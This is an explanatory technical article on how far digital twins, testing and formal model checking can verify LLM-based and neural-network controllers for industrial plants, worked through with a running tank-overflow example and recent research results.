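# Verifying generative learned controllers for industrial plants: what digital twins, tests and formal rule checks can guarantee

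## What is being verified, and why can its outputs not be listed?

A refinery or a waterworks has hundreds of automatic controllers that read instruments and operate valves, pumps and heaters. Most of them follow fixed logic that an engineer wrote, that other engineers can read, and that does the same thing under the same conditions. In the past few years, researchers and some manufacturers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the trained text generators behind chatbots, for parts of this work. A model used this way is called a *generative learned controller*. It generates commands, plans or control code, usually by random sampling, instead of evaluating fixed logic.

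Xia's Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), calls the older kind of system an automaton, which works in a closed, predictable setting and cannot adapt to conditions outside its predefined scenarios. The newer kind can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, which makes it hard to check. Engineers have long relied on two methods of checking. One is simulation on a *digital twin*, a simulation model of one particular plant that is kept up to date with data. The other is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model meets a *specification*, a precise, machine-checkable statement of which behaviours are allowed. Both methods were developed around logic that is fixed and readable.

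### From sensor to safety system

In control engineering, the plant is the physical process being controlled, such as a tank, a reactor or a production line. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the control loop in its 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a *setpoint*, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a switch) carries out the command, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the setpoint of another, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the loop.

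In much of industry the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the same program over and over. In each pass, called a *scan*, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program, writes its outputs and waits for the next cycle. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules*, a manufacturer's manual page, lists eight steps; the extra ones mostly exchange data with other devices and save stored values. PLC programs also store values between scans in timers, counters and latches, so the same inputs can correctly produce different outputs at different times.

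An *interlock* is a fixed rule that overrides the ordinary controller, blocking or forcing an action when a stated condition holds, for instance "no filling while the high-level switch is on". HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, uses the word only for rules that stop an operator or a controller from taking a hazardous action. It calls a device a trip if it detects that the plant has left its safe limits and forces the plant back to a safe state. Hazardous plants add a *safety system*, separate equipment with its own sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the ordinary controller does. The safety system can be trusted because it is separate, so it should keep working if the ordinary controller fails.

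### A tank to reason about

One small plant can carry most of the arguments. A tank has a cross-section of 2.0 square metres, and its level must not pass 4.0 m. A generative controller chooses the inflow, anywhere from 0 to 0.02 cubic metres per second, and chooses again every 60 seconds. Between decisions a PLC holds the inflow at the chosen value. Liquid leaves through an outlet, which may be blocked without anyone knowing. With $h$ for the level in metres and $q$ for flow in cubic metres per second, one decision changes the level like this:

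$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \frac{60\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})}{2.0}$$

If the outlet is blocked, $q_{\text{out}}$ is zero and full inflow raises the level by 0.6 m per decision. An empty tank then reaches the limit after 400 seconds, during the seventh decision. If the level is already above 3.4 m, a single decision for full inflow takes it past the limit, and no later decision can lower it while the outlet is blocked.

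The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* explains how Tank 912 at an English oil depot overflowed with petrol in December 2005. The staff's level gauge stuck, and the independent high-level switch meant to shut off filling automatically was inoperable. No learned controller was involved, but the case shows how much can depend on an accurate level reading.

### Three jobs for a generative controller

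"An LLM controls the plant" can mean at least three things, and they call for different checks.

The model may write control code before the plant runs. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, applied in the product environment of the robot maker KUKA. An LLM drafts a program in Structured Text, a common PLC language. The surrounding software compiles the draft, loads a test copy, forces its inputs and monitors its outputs. It accepts the program only after logging a pass for every required check. Any edit voids all earlier passes, because even a small change to an initial value can make several checks fail. For the tank, the LLM would write the program that controls the inlet valve.

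The model may instead propose actions while the plant runs. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which monitoring software detects a fault and LLM agents draft a recovery plan down to individual commands, such as opening a named valve to 30%. Deterministic software simulates the plan and checks it against interlocks and operating limits before any command is carried out. If the agents don't produce an acceptable plan in time, the safety system takes over. In one of the two test plants, a simulated stirred reactor, the agents adjust only setpoints, and conventional control loops still operate the valves.

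Finally, the model may set the actuators itself. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five LLMs could hold the air in a half-metre box at a changing target temperature for about six hours. Every 60 seconds, the model received the temperatures and the setpoint and returned a heater power, an on-off fan command and a sentence or two of explanation. The best model, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, kept the air within 0.086 °C of the target on average. The two smallest models never held the target temperature.

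These categories overlap. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used one framework both to plan fault recovery and to set the power of two laboratory heaters. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, uses a coarser division into indirect and direct use. It also notes that evaluations rarely cover large, safety-critical or strongly nonlinear plants. This fits the examples here, which are a box, a bench of heaters and two simulated process units.

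This division determines what has to be verified. Generated code stays fixed once it is written, so engineers can examine it once, as if a person had written it, and need not repeat the work until someone changes the code. Proposals and direct commands are new each time. When Vyas, Gill and colleagues ran the same simulated pump degradation ten times with GPT-4o-mini, five runs ended in a successful recovery and five did not. The model always included every actuator the plan required, but in the failed runs it also switched on the main pump, which should have stayed off. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run. Both are small, older models, and current ones would probably do better. Even so, one good proposal does not guarantee that the next will be good, so someone must either check each proposal as it comes or establish something about the model that produces them.

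Delay is a bigger problem in direct control. On the heater hardware, Vyas and Mercangöz measured an average of 34 seconds per decision and a worst case of 73 seconds, which is longer than the tank's decision interval. If the PLC holds the last value while it waits, a command for full inflow into a blocked tank keeps raising the level by a centimetre every second.

*Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), ranks the published methods in roughly this order and finds that guarantees weaken as the LLM moves closer to the actuators. That seems right as a description of the literature, but the pattern need not always hold. Generated code has the strong guarantee only if someone verifies it, and a check can limit each command that a direct controller issues.

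### Counting the outputs

The outputs of a simple interlock can be enumerated, although people often say that those of a generative controller cannot. An interlock with 12 on-off inputs and no memory has $2^{12}$ = 4,096 cases, and a test rig that tries one case per 10-millisecond scan finishes in 41 seconds. Adding 20 bits of memory raises the number of combinations to $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, which would take the same rig about 16 months.

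An LLM has far more possible outputs. It generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and usually draws one at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$ possible 50-token replies. The models that Østensen and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, which gives between about $10^{225}$ and $10^{270}$. A machine checking a billion replies a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through on the order of $10^{26}$ by now.

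Almost all of those replies are gibberish that the model would practically never produce, and very few of the rest differ in ways that affect the plant. Østensen and colleagues required a fixed reply format from which software extracts the two commands. The heater in their box has 21 settings and the fan has two, so there are only 42 possible pairs of commands, whatever explanation the model gives. For the tank, the command is one number between 0 and 0.02. That range alone ensures that the level cannot rise by more than 0.6 m in one decision, whatever text the model produces.

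A large or infinite number of outputs does not by itself prevent a proof. For example, an ordinary feedback controller for the tank, with a setpoint of 3.0 m, might set the inflow to 0.02 times the distance from the level to the setpoint, capped at 0.02, and to zero once the level is at or above 3.0 m. The level and the command both vary continuously, so this controller has infinitely many possible outputs, but the proof that it never overfills the tank takes only a few lines. The worst case is a blocked outlet, because an open outlet only lowers the level. With the outlet blocked and a level $h$ between 2.0 and 3.0 m, one decision raises the level by $30 \times 0.02\,(3.0 - h) = 0.6\,(3.0 - h)$, which is at most 60% of the remaining distance, so the level ends no higher than 3.0 m. Below 2.0 m the cap applies and the level ends below 2.6 m. Above 3.0 m nothing flows in. This proof covers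 every level, duration and pattern of blockage without listing individual cases.

The proof works because a short formula describes how the controller gets from its input to its output. An LLM is also a fixed mathematical function, from the input text to a set of probabilities, but its formula has billions of parameters and nobody can use it in a proof like the one above. Du and Chan add that LLMs lack the properties that analyses of other learned controllers rely on, in particular a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. In the heated box example, Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept the average error below 1 °C until the researchers changed its instructions to make low heater use the first priority. It then almost stopped heating, tried to regulate the temperature with the fan, and was off by 6.5 °C on average. Two of the other models received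 the same instruction and stayed within 0.2 °C. An engineer could have computed the effect of such a change beforehand with the feedback formula, but the researchers had to run Mistral to find out.

Random sampling causes less of the difficulty than it appears to. Vyas and Mercangöz set the sampling "temperature" to zero, which makes a model favour its most likely token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same or nearly the same reply. Repeatable replies help incident investigators, but they do not shorten the list of possible prompts and replies, because each different level reading makes a different prompt.

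### For all cases, with a probability, or for the cases tried

*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking whether the specification and the system suit the real need, for example whether 4.0 m is the right limit for this tank and whether the level gauge reads correctly. *Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with what is expected, and it can be used for either verification or validation.

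Published work uses these terms more loosely. Tu and colleagues call testing in this sense "runtime validation". Their headline figure is a mean "verified-pass" rate of 72.6%, where a program counts as a verified pass if formal checking confirms at least 80% of its required properties. A program can therefore pass with up to a fifth of those properties violated or undecided, possibly including the interlock.

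The strongest guarantee is that, from any starting level up to 3.0 m, the level never passes 4.0 m, whatever the outlet does. Only a proof can support a claim about all cases, and the proof is about a model of the plant. The argument for the feedback controller depends on the assumptions that the gauge is right, the valve delivers the commanded flow, and the tank's cross-section is 2.0 square metres. If the gauge sticks, as it did at Buncefield, the tank can overflow even though the proof is still correct for the model.

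A weaker guarantee gives a probability, for example that the level has a less than one in a thousand chance of passing 4.0 m in a randomly drawn eight-hour shift. To define "randomly drawn", the guarantee must state how often each starting level, demand and blockage occurs. If the probability is estimated from a sample, the guarantee must also state a confidence level. Du and Chan similarly assume a bound on the chance that an LLM's output strays from the ideal one by more than a given amount. They derive stability of the whole loop from that bound, and they call the result a design template, not a theorem. The bound still has to be justified for each model and plant.

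The weakest guarantee covers only the cases tried, for example that the level stayed below 4.0 m in 500 simulated shifts. On its own, this implies nothing about the next shift, and it depends heavily on what the testers looked at. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-written PLC programs by running each one beside a reference program and comparing all outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of generating the code, 84% of the attempts compiled and 72% matched the reference throughout. A match means agreement only on the supplied scenarios, and the median task had a single scenario of 15 scans.

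One of the failures shows that an error can disappear before a test ends. The task was a four-bit shift register, in which each stored bit should move one place along when a signal arrives. The generated program copied the bits in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all four places within a single scan. Starting from 1111, it produced 0000 where the reference gave 0111. Two scans later a reset cleared both registers, and the two programs agreed again at the end. Comparing only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 failures in which a program ran but gave wrong outputs at some point. Comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34.

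## What does formal rule checking prove about industrial control logic?

The feedback controller for the tank was easy to verify by hand because it was a single formula. PLC programs have timers, latches and sometimes thousands of lines, so engineers use software called a *model checker* instead. Given a program and a rule, it tries either to prove that the program can never break the rule or to find a sequence of inputs that makes it do so. Someone must first write the rule in a form the checker can read.

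### Turning plant rules into specifications

Plant engineers already write many of their rules as tables. A *cause-and-effect matrix* lists conditions down the side and actions across the top, and its entries show which conditions trigger which action. One for the tank might look like this:

| Condition | Close inlet valve | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|
| High-level switch is on | A1 | A1 |
| Level gauge reads above 3.4 m | A2 | |
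| Liquid is leaving through the outlet | NA2 | |

Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, use this notation. Within a column, entries with the same number must hold together, different numbers are alternatives, and N means that the condition must be absent. The valve therefore closes if the switch is on, or if the level is above 3.4 m while nothing flows out:

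$$\text{Close} = \text{High} \lor (\text{Above3.4} \land \lnot\,\text{Outflow})$$

A matrix has no memory, so it suits interlocks better than sequences. For sequences, engineers can draw a *state machine*, which shows the operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. They can also attach an *assertion* to a point in the program, such as "at the end of every scan, the valve is closed or the high-level switch is off".

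Rules about how a level behaves over time need *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Signal temporal logic* is the version for continuously varying quantities. In this notation, the tank rule for an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,28800]}\;\big(4.0 - h(t) > 0\big)$$

The G means "always". *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) explains that the condition in brackets must hold at every moment of the interval.

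The same formula also yields a number, the *robustness margin*, which measures how far a run was from breaking the rule. At a single moment the margin is 4.0 minus the level. In the definition that *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives, "always" takes the minimum over time:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 28800} \big(4.0 - h(t)\big) = 4.0 - \max_{0 \le t \le 28800} h(t)$$

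If the limit is 4 m, a shift in which the level peaked at 3.7 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one in which it peaked at 4.1 m has a margin of −0.1 m. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the general result that a run with a positive margin satisfied the rule and a run with a negative margin violated it. When "and" joins two rules, the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins. If one rule is in metres and the other in degrees, someone has to rescale the margins before comparing them means much.

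A margin describes one run. Engineers can use margins to find near misses in a set of tests, but they need a model checker to prove a claim about every possible run.

### From a program to a proof

The checker first translates the PLC program into a *transition system*, a set of states and a description of which state can follow which. Each state records the program's current outputs and everything it carries from one scan to the next, such as latches and timer values, and each step between states represents one scan.

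At the start of each scan, every input may take any value that its type allows, so nobody has to predict what the operators or sensors will do. A proof covers every sequence of inputs, including many that no real plant would produce.

The checker then looks for a run that starts at power-up and ends in a state that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it prints the inputs and outputs scan by scan as a *counterexample*. If it shows that no such run exists, it has a proof. If it runs out of time or otherwise fails to settle the question, the result is "unknown".

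A two-line interlock for the tank is small enough to check by hand:

```
Trip  := High OR (Trip AND NOT Reset);
Valve := Request AND NOT Trip;
```

The controller turns Request on to request liquid. The high-level switch, High, sets Trip, which stays on until the switch has cleared and an operator presses Reset. The rule is that the valve is never open at the end of a scan in which High is on. The three inputs (Request, High and Reset) and the remembered bit, Trip, have 16 possible combinations. If High is off, the rule holds because it applies only when High is on. Otherwise, the first line turns Trip on, whatever its earlier value, and the second line then closes the valve. The rule therefore holds on every scan, from any starting state, however long the program runs.

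Swapping the two lines introduces an error. If Trip is off when High and Request both come on, the program first opens the valve, because Trip still has its value from the previous scan, and then turns Trip on. This is a counterexample one scan long. The valve closes in the next scan, so with 10-millisecond scans the error lets in an extra 0.2 litres and raises the level by 0.1 millimetres.

An engineer could restore the original order. If the rule was stricter than the tank needs, they could instead replace it with a weaker rule that the valve is never open for two scans in a row while the switch is on. The swapped program obeys this weaker rule, but the proof takes more work.

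### Bounded checking and k-induction

*Bounded model checking* turns a fixed number of consecutive scans into one large logical formula and has a solver search for inputs that break the rule. It is a good way to find errors, but if it finds none in 1,000 scans of 10 milliseconds each, it has covered only the first ten seconds after start-up.

*k-induction* extends the result to every later scan if two checks succeed. The base case is a bounded check of the first $k$ scans. The inductive step checks that after any $k$ consecutive states that obey the rule, starting from any state, the next state must obey it too.

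For the swapped program, let $c$ count the consecutive scans in which the valve has been open while the switch was on. The weaker rule is then $c \le 1$. With $k = 1$ the inductive step fails, because the solver can start from a state in which $c = 1$ and Trip is off, turn High and Request on, and reach $c = 2$. The inductive step does not exclude that starting state, even though the program can never be in it. If $c = 1$, the switch was on in the last scan, and the program turned Trip on before that scan ended.

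With $k = 2$, the solver has to go through one real scan before the scan in question. After that scan, $c$ is either 0 or 1. If $c = 0$, the next scan can raise it to at most 1. If $c = 1$, the switch was on, so Trip is on and the valve closes in the next scan. The inductive step now succeeds. The base case also holds because the program starts with $c = 0$ and Trip off, so the proof is complete.

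Other checkers compute the *reachable set*, which is every state the program can get into from start-up, and test the rule on each one. This set excludes the impossible state that made the induction with $k = 1$ fail. However, it can become enormous, since one timer that counts to 32,767 can multiply the number of states by 32,768.

### The access system at GSI

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe how the particle physics laboratory CERN used its model checker, PLCverif, on a program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program runs the personnel access system that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams at FAIR, GSI's new accelerator facility. It is highly configurable, with too many combinations to test exhaustively.

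Three teams worked independently. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, a group at CERN wrote the program, and another CERN group verified it. When the checker found a discrepancy, the verifiers reported it to the GSI engineers, who traced the cause with the developers. The verifiers then checked the corrected program or requirement, and the teams repeated the process until they found no more discrepancies. As far as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues know, no organisation had previously entrusted another with the formal verification of a complete, real-world, safety-critical PLC project.

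Many of the problems found by formal verification are in the written rules. Across CERN's PLC projects, including this one, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written rule left that behavior out. In one simplified example, an output must turn on when an "up" signal arrives and turn off when a "down" signal arrives. Neither requirement covers both signals arriving together, so the result depends on the order of the program's lines. The verifiers also found ordinary bugs and misspelled variable names. Much of the benefit of formal verification may therefore come from having to write precise rules.

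The GSI program also uses function blocks whose code the manufacturer, Siemens, keeps hidden. A checker needs that code, so the verifiers wrote their own replacements. One hidden block, FDBACK, raises an error if a feedback signal does not take its expected value within a set time. The verifiers studied its documentation, ran it in Siemens's simulator while forcing the inputs by hand, and recorded the outputs scan by scan. They then wrote about 100 lines of code to imitate the block and used PLCverif to prove that the imitation reproduced the recordings.

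Six tables of 25 scans each were recorded for FDBACK. The block has five on-off inputs, which allow $2^{125}$, or about $4 \times 10^{37}$, different input sequences of that length. Most of these must exercise the same few behaviours, and the verifiers chose scenarios to cover every situation in the documentation, so the imitation is probably right. But the proof for the access system covers all inputs only if the imitation matches the hidden block everywhere, and the evidence for that is only a sample of input sequences. If the block has an undocumented behaviour that no scenario triggered, the imitation lacks it and the proof succeeds without covering it.

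### Benchmarks for ladder diagrams

Engineers write many interlocks as *ladder diagrams*, a graphical notation modelled on relay circuits. PLCverif does not accept ladder diagrams, but in 2026 a group at the University of Manchester and the Federal University of Amazonas published a series of tools that translate them for ESBMC, an existing model checker.

The June version, *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), uses k-induction. The paper compares it with nuXmv, a checker that PLCverif can call for proofs covering all scans. On programs with two integer timers, ESBMC-PLC+ finished within 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv's reachable-set method took about 86 seconds, 400 to 2,000 times as long. With eight timers, nuXmv did not finish within the two-minute limit.

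An October revision of *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 241 benchmark programs. The tool proved 127 of them safe, correctly found violations in 90, and refused 17 that used features it does not support. It also reported the remaining seven as safe, but only because the arithmetic in the model overflowed, so the researchers did not count them as correct. No verdict contradicted the benchmark's current labels, but the researchers had changed one label, for a motor interlock, after an earlier run disagreed with it. A check that bypassed their translator supported the change. A typical run took 0.03 seconds.

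These are good results on small programs, and the group wrote 217 of the 241 itself. The best independent support comes from PLCverif. The group converted 207 of the programs to a language PLCverif accepts and ran it on them with a reachable-set checker. PLCverif agreed with ESBMC-PLC every time and took at most two seconds per run. Ten of those programs contained timers, so the huge speed difference in June may be partly due to how the group had encoded timers for nuXmv.

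The October paper also shows a weakness in ESBMC's inductive step, which is stricter than the textbook version because it checks the rule after the first scan from an arbitrary state. It can therefore prove only rules that every individual scan preserves, and would presumably return "unknown" for the two-scan tank rule. To measure this, Dantas and colleagues built programs in which two redundant channels must always agree, with the input passing through up to 16 stages, and others in which two counters must stay equal. ESBMC-PLC found every planted bug but could not prove any of the correct versions, all of which PLCverif proved with its reachable-set checker.

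### Checking the translation

A model checker verifies its own translation of the program, and the translation can be wrong. To test for this, *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives a separate, executable definition of what ladder diagrams mean. The paper compares the definition's timers and counters, scan by scan, with the code run by OpenPLC, an open-source PLC system. It then uses the definition to recheck the verdicts of the model checker ESBMC-PLC as it stood in July.

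The two agreed on 10 of 13 programs, and all three disagreements came from timers that the translator mishandled. One program controls a stairwell light, which a motion sensor turns on and a timer keeps on afterwards. The rule allowed the light to be on only while the sensor is active or the manual switch is on, so the timer breaks it as soon as the person has walked past. But the translator dropped the timer, warning that it could not yet model it, and ESBMC-PLC declared the program safe. In two versions of a traffic-light program, the translator made the opposite mistake. It let four timers take any values, and the checker reported a conflict with all four phases on at once, which the real timers can never produce. The false proof is the more serious error because it could let a dangerous program into service, while the false alarm only wastes an engineer's time.

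The October version models the timer and finds the stairwell violation within two scans. The rule is wrong, because a stairwell light is supposed to stay on after someone passes. The tool also gave a warning that led to a real bug. The manual button never works, because when someone presses it, one part of the diagram turns the switch variable on and the next turns it off within the same scan.

Dantas and colleagues have now proved that, under eight stated hypotheses, one pass through the translated loop matches one scan of the diagram. The proof is on paper, has not been checked by machine, and covers only the translation rules as written. To catch mistakes in the software that applies those rules, they use a separate query to compare the translated program with C code from MATIEC, an independent compiler. Of 413 programs they collected from GitHub, the tool accepted 115 and could compare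 104, and it found no differences in those. The comparison covers only a single scan and would miss any error that MATIEC shares.

The extra checks seem worthwhile. The group lists 17 defects or groups of defects that it found in the translator during development. Six of these could have produced a false "safe" result. For each of the six, the group has either fixed the problem or made the tool refuse the programs that trigger it.

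Even when the translation is correct, a rule can hold without constraining the program. Suppose a rule requires the pump to be off whenever the fault latch is on, but the latch can never come on. The rule then holds whatever the pump does. ESBMC-PLC checks for such cases and found two among 207 rules. A more common problem is that the rules leave most of the program's behaviour unconstrained. In the K-ESBMC study, Dantas and colleagues introduced 60 small faults into two of the benchmark programs. Forty of them changed what the program did, but only 11 of those violated the rules supplied with the benchmarks.

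### Differences between verified code and the device

A correct program can also behave differently on the device that runs it. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives an example that could apply to the tank. A sensor reports the level as a whole number from 0 to 1,023. To convert the reading to a percentage, the program first multiplies it by 100, and an alarm comes on at 80%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the checker proves that the alarm works. Many cheap controllers use 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 32,767. When the tank is about 88% full, the sensor reads 898 and the product should be 89,800, but it wraps around to 24,264. The program therefore computes 23% and the alarm stays off. The computed percentage can never exceed 32 on such a board, so the alarm can never sound.

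Even when set to 16 bits, the checker can raise false alarms unless each input is limited to the range of its sensor. When the group tried this setting on 123 programs written by other people, the checker reported overflows in 54. Every report was a false alarm because it depended on sensor readings that the hardware cannot produce, such as −32,764. After the group limited the inputs to their sensor ranges, all 54 alarms disappeared. The checker then proved 32 programs free of overflow and returned "unknown" for the other 91.

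Dantas and colleagues found no real overflow in those 123 programs, so the fault may be rare. But the experiment shows that the results depend heavily on the assumed input ranges. The check produces false alarms if the ranges are too wide and can miss real violations if they are too narrow. The group did not run any of the programs on physical boards, so the results also depend on their description of the hardware.

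A proven limit on response time may also fail to hold if a scan takes longer than the proof assumed. In the October paper, the group proved that a timer would respond within 50 milliseconds if every scan took 10 milliseconds. When they ran MATIEC's timer code with one scan stretched to 40 milliseconds, the response took 80 milliseconds.

### Which assumptions a generative controller breaks

A proof about a PLC program therefore depends on several assumptions:

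- The code in the controller is the code that someone verified, and it does not change.
- The translation preserves its meaning, including the meaning of any hidden blocks.
- Scans and timers stay within the stated limits.
- The hardware computes as the model does, and real inputs stay within their assumed ranges.
- The rules express what the plant needs.

An LLM that writes PLC code before the plant starts need not violate any of these conditions, because a checker can translate the finished program like any other. Rerunning the checks after an edit adds little delay when each run takes a fraction of a second.

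A controller that generates commands during operation violates the first assumption, because no readable program determines its next command. Even if the model never changes, it is far too large to translate into a transition system. The verifiers at GSI wrote a stand-in for FDBACK from samples, but this method is unlikely to work for an LLM. FDBACK has a manual and a handful of on-off inputs, whereas no manual describes an LLM's response to each prompt.

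A generative controller can also break the timing assumption, as the laboratory heater controller's slow replies showed. The rules are also more likely to be inadequate, because engineers write them for the actions they expect, and a generative controller may combine permitted actions in a way nobody considered.

Using an LLM does not change the translation or the hardware model of the surrounding PLC program, so much of the guarantee still holds. In the two-line interlock, Request was a free input. The proof made no assumption about where requests came from, so it holds whether an operator, a formula or an LLM sends them. If the LLM sends a number instead, such as an inflow, the PLC has to enforce the range that the proof assumes.

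However, the rule concerns only a switch and a valve. An LLM that never requests liquid would satisfy it, even though the tank would run dry. Keeping the level below 4.0 m also depends on facts about the plant. If the switch sits at 3.9 m and the valve takes ten seconds to close, full inflow into a blocked tank could raise the level by up to another 0.1 m, to the limit. The switch would then have to be lower, but checking the PLC code alone would not reveal this.

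## Can the learned controller itself be formally verified?

A learned controller can often be formally verified if it is a small neural network. The network has no readable rules, but it is a chain of simple arithmetic, so software can compute limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Combining those limits with the plant equations gives a reachable set for the controller and plant together.

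### A controller with two neurons

A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on, or passes on zero if the sum is negative. This operation is known as ReLU, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The feedback controller for the tank happens to be a network of two such neurons:

$$q_{\text{in}} = 0.02\,\big[\text{ReLU}(3-h) - \text{ReLU}(2-h)\big]$$

Below 2.0 m both neurons are on and the bracket equals 1. Between 2.0 and 3.0 m only the first is on, and above 3.0 m neither is. If the outlet is blocked, one decision changes the level to

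$$h_{\text{next}} = h + 0.6\,\big[\text{ReLU}(3-h) - \text{ReLU}(2-h)\big]$$

Suppose the level starts anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 m, and after one decision it can only be between 2.1 and 2.8 m. Finding this set of possible levels exactly is usually too hard for a large network, so a verifier computes a larger set that certainly contains it.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here the first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Their difference lies between 0 and 1.5, which puts the next level between 1.5 and 3.4 m. This range is much too wide, because a difference of 1.5 would require a level of 1.5 m for the first neuron and at least 2.0 m for the second, but both receive the same level.

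*Linear bound propagation* avoids this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the level. Over the starting range the first neuron is always on, so it equals $3-h$ exactly. The second may be on or off, and two straight lines enclose it:

$$0 \le \text{ReLU}(2-h) \le 1.25 - 0.5h$$

Substituting both into the tank equation gives

$$0.7h + 1.05 \;\le\; h_{\text{next}} \;\le\; 0.4h + 1.8$$

The lower line is lowest at $h = 1.5$ m, and the upper line is highest at $h = 2.5$ m. The next level therefore lies between 2.1 and 2.8 m, which is the true range. The verifier then uses this range as the starting range for the next decision.

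| Method | Level after one decision (m) | Level after two decisions (m) |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 2.1 to 2.8 | 2.64 to 2.92 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.5 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Linear bounds | 2.1 to 2.8 | 2.64 to 2.92 |

After two decisions, the interval method can no longer rule out a level above 4.0 m, although this controller never takes the tank past 3.0 m. The result is inconclusive, because showing a violation requires a counterexample. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for one falsification.

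Linear bounds are exact here only because the example is small. In a larger network, every neuron that may be on or off adds slack, which passes into the next layer and then into the next time step. Verifiers recover precision by splitting the problem. Cutting the starting range at 2.0 m and handling each half separately narrows the bounds on the next level to between 1.8 and 3.1 m, even with interval arithmetic. *Branch and bound* keeps splitting the pieces that remain inconclusive. This can take a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of 12 variables once makes 4,096 pieces.

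### How far closed-loop proofs reach

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies these ideas in a tool called CLIPPER, which puts linear bounds around both the network and the plant equations. CLIPPER first computes one box of possible states per time step, which is quick but loses the relations between variables. If that fails, it carries the linear bounds across many steps at once and splits where necessary.

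They ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the 12 closed-loop problems in the 2025 suite of ARCH-COMP, an annual verification competition. CLIPPER solved ten, more than any other tool. In four of those ten, however, the specification is false, and "solved" only means that the tool computed a reachable set. It certified six of the eight problems whose specifications hold:

| Plant | State variables | Neurons in the controller | CLIPPER's result |
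|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | certified in 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | certified in 0.7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | certified in 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | certified in 79 s |
| Navigation, robustly trained | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | certified in 106 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | certified in 865 s |
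| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | inconclusive |

None of the other tools certified the quadrotor or the docking problem either.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify at this scale. The unicycle controller has 500, but in a first pass Akinwande and colleagues found only seven that could switch on or off within the computed sets. Most of the looseness in those sets came from the plant equations. Training also affects how long verification takes. The two navigation controllers have the same layout, but CLIPPER certified the one trained to resist disturbances eight times as fast as the other, and CORA, its closest rival, certified it 36 times as fast.

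The tools analysed versions of the plants that jump from one time step to the next, so the proofs don't cover what happens between steps. The certified runs last 3 to 20 seconds of plant time and at most 50 steps, whereas an eight-hour shift at the tank has 480 decisions. A proof can sometimes extend indefinitely if the reachable set falls back inside the starting set. This works for the blocked tank, since any level from 1.5 to 3.0 m leads to another level in that range.

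Cameras make the problem much harder, because a verifier needs an equation that turns the state of the plant into an image. *Closing the Loop* includes an emergency braking system in which a small generative model replaces the camera and draws the image from the distance to the obstacle. An earlier study by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 unresolved. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 unresolved. One of its methods marks a cell as safe, without examining the network, if drag alone would stop the car in time.

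### Larger networks, without a plant

Verifiers can handle far bigger networks if they leave out the plant and check only whether every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification when the network is a controller. For the tank, it could prove that the network never outputs an inflow command above half the maximum when the level is above 3.0 m, but it would not show where the level ends up after ten decisions.

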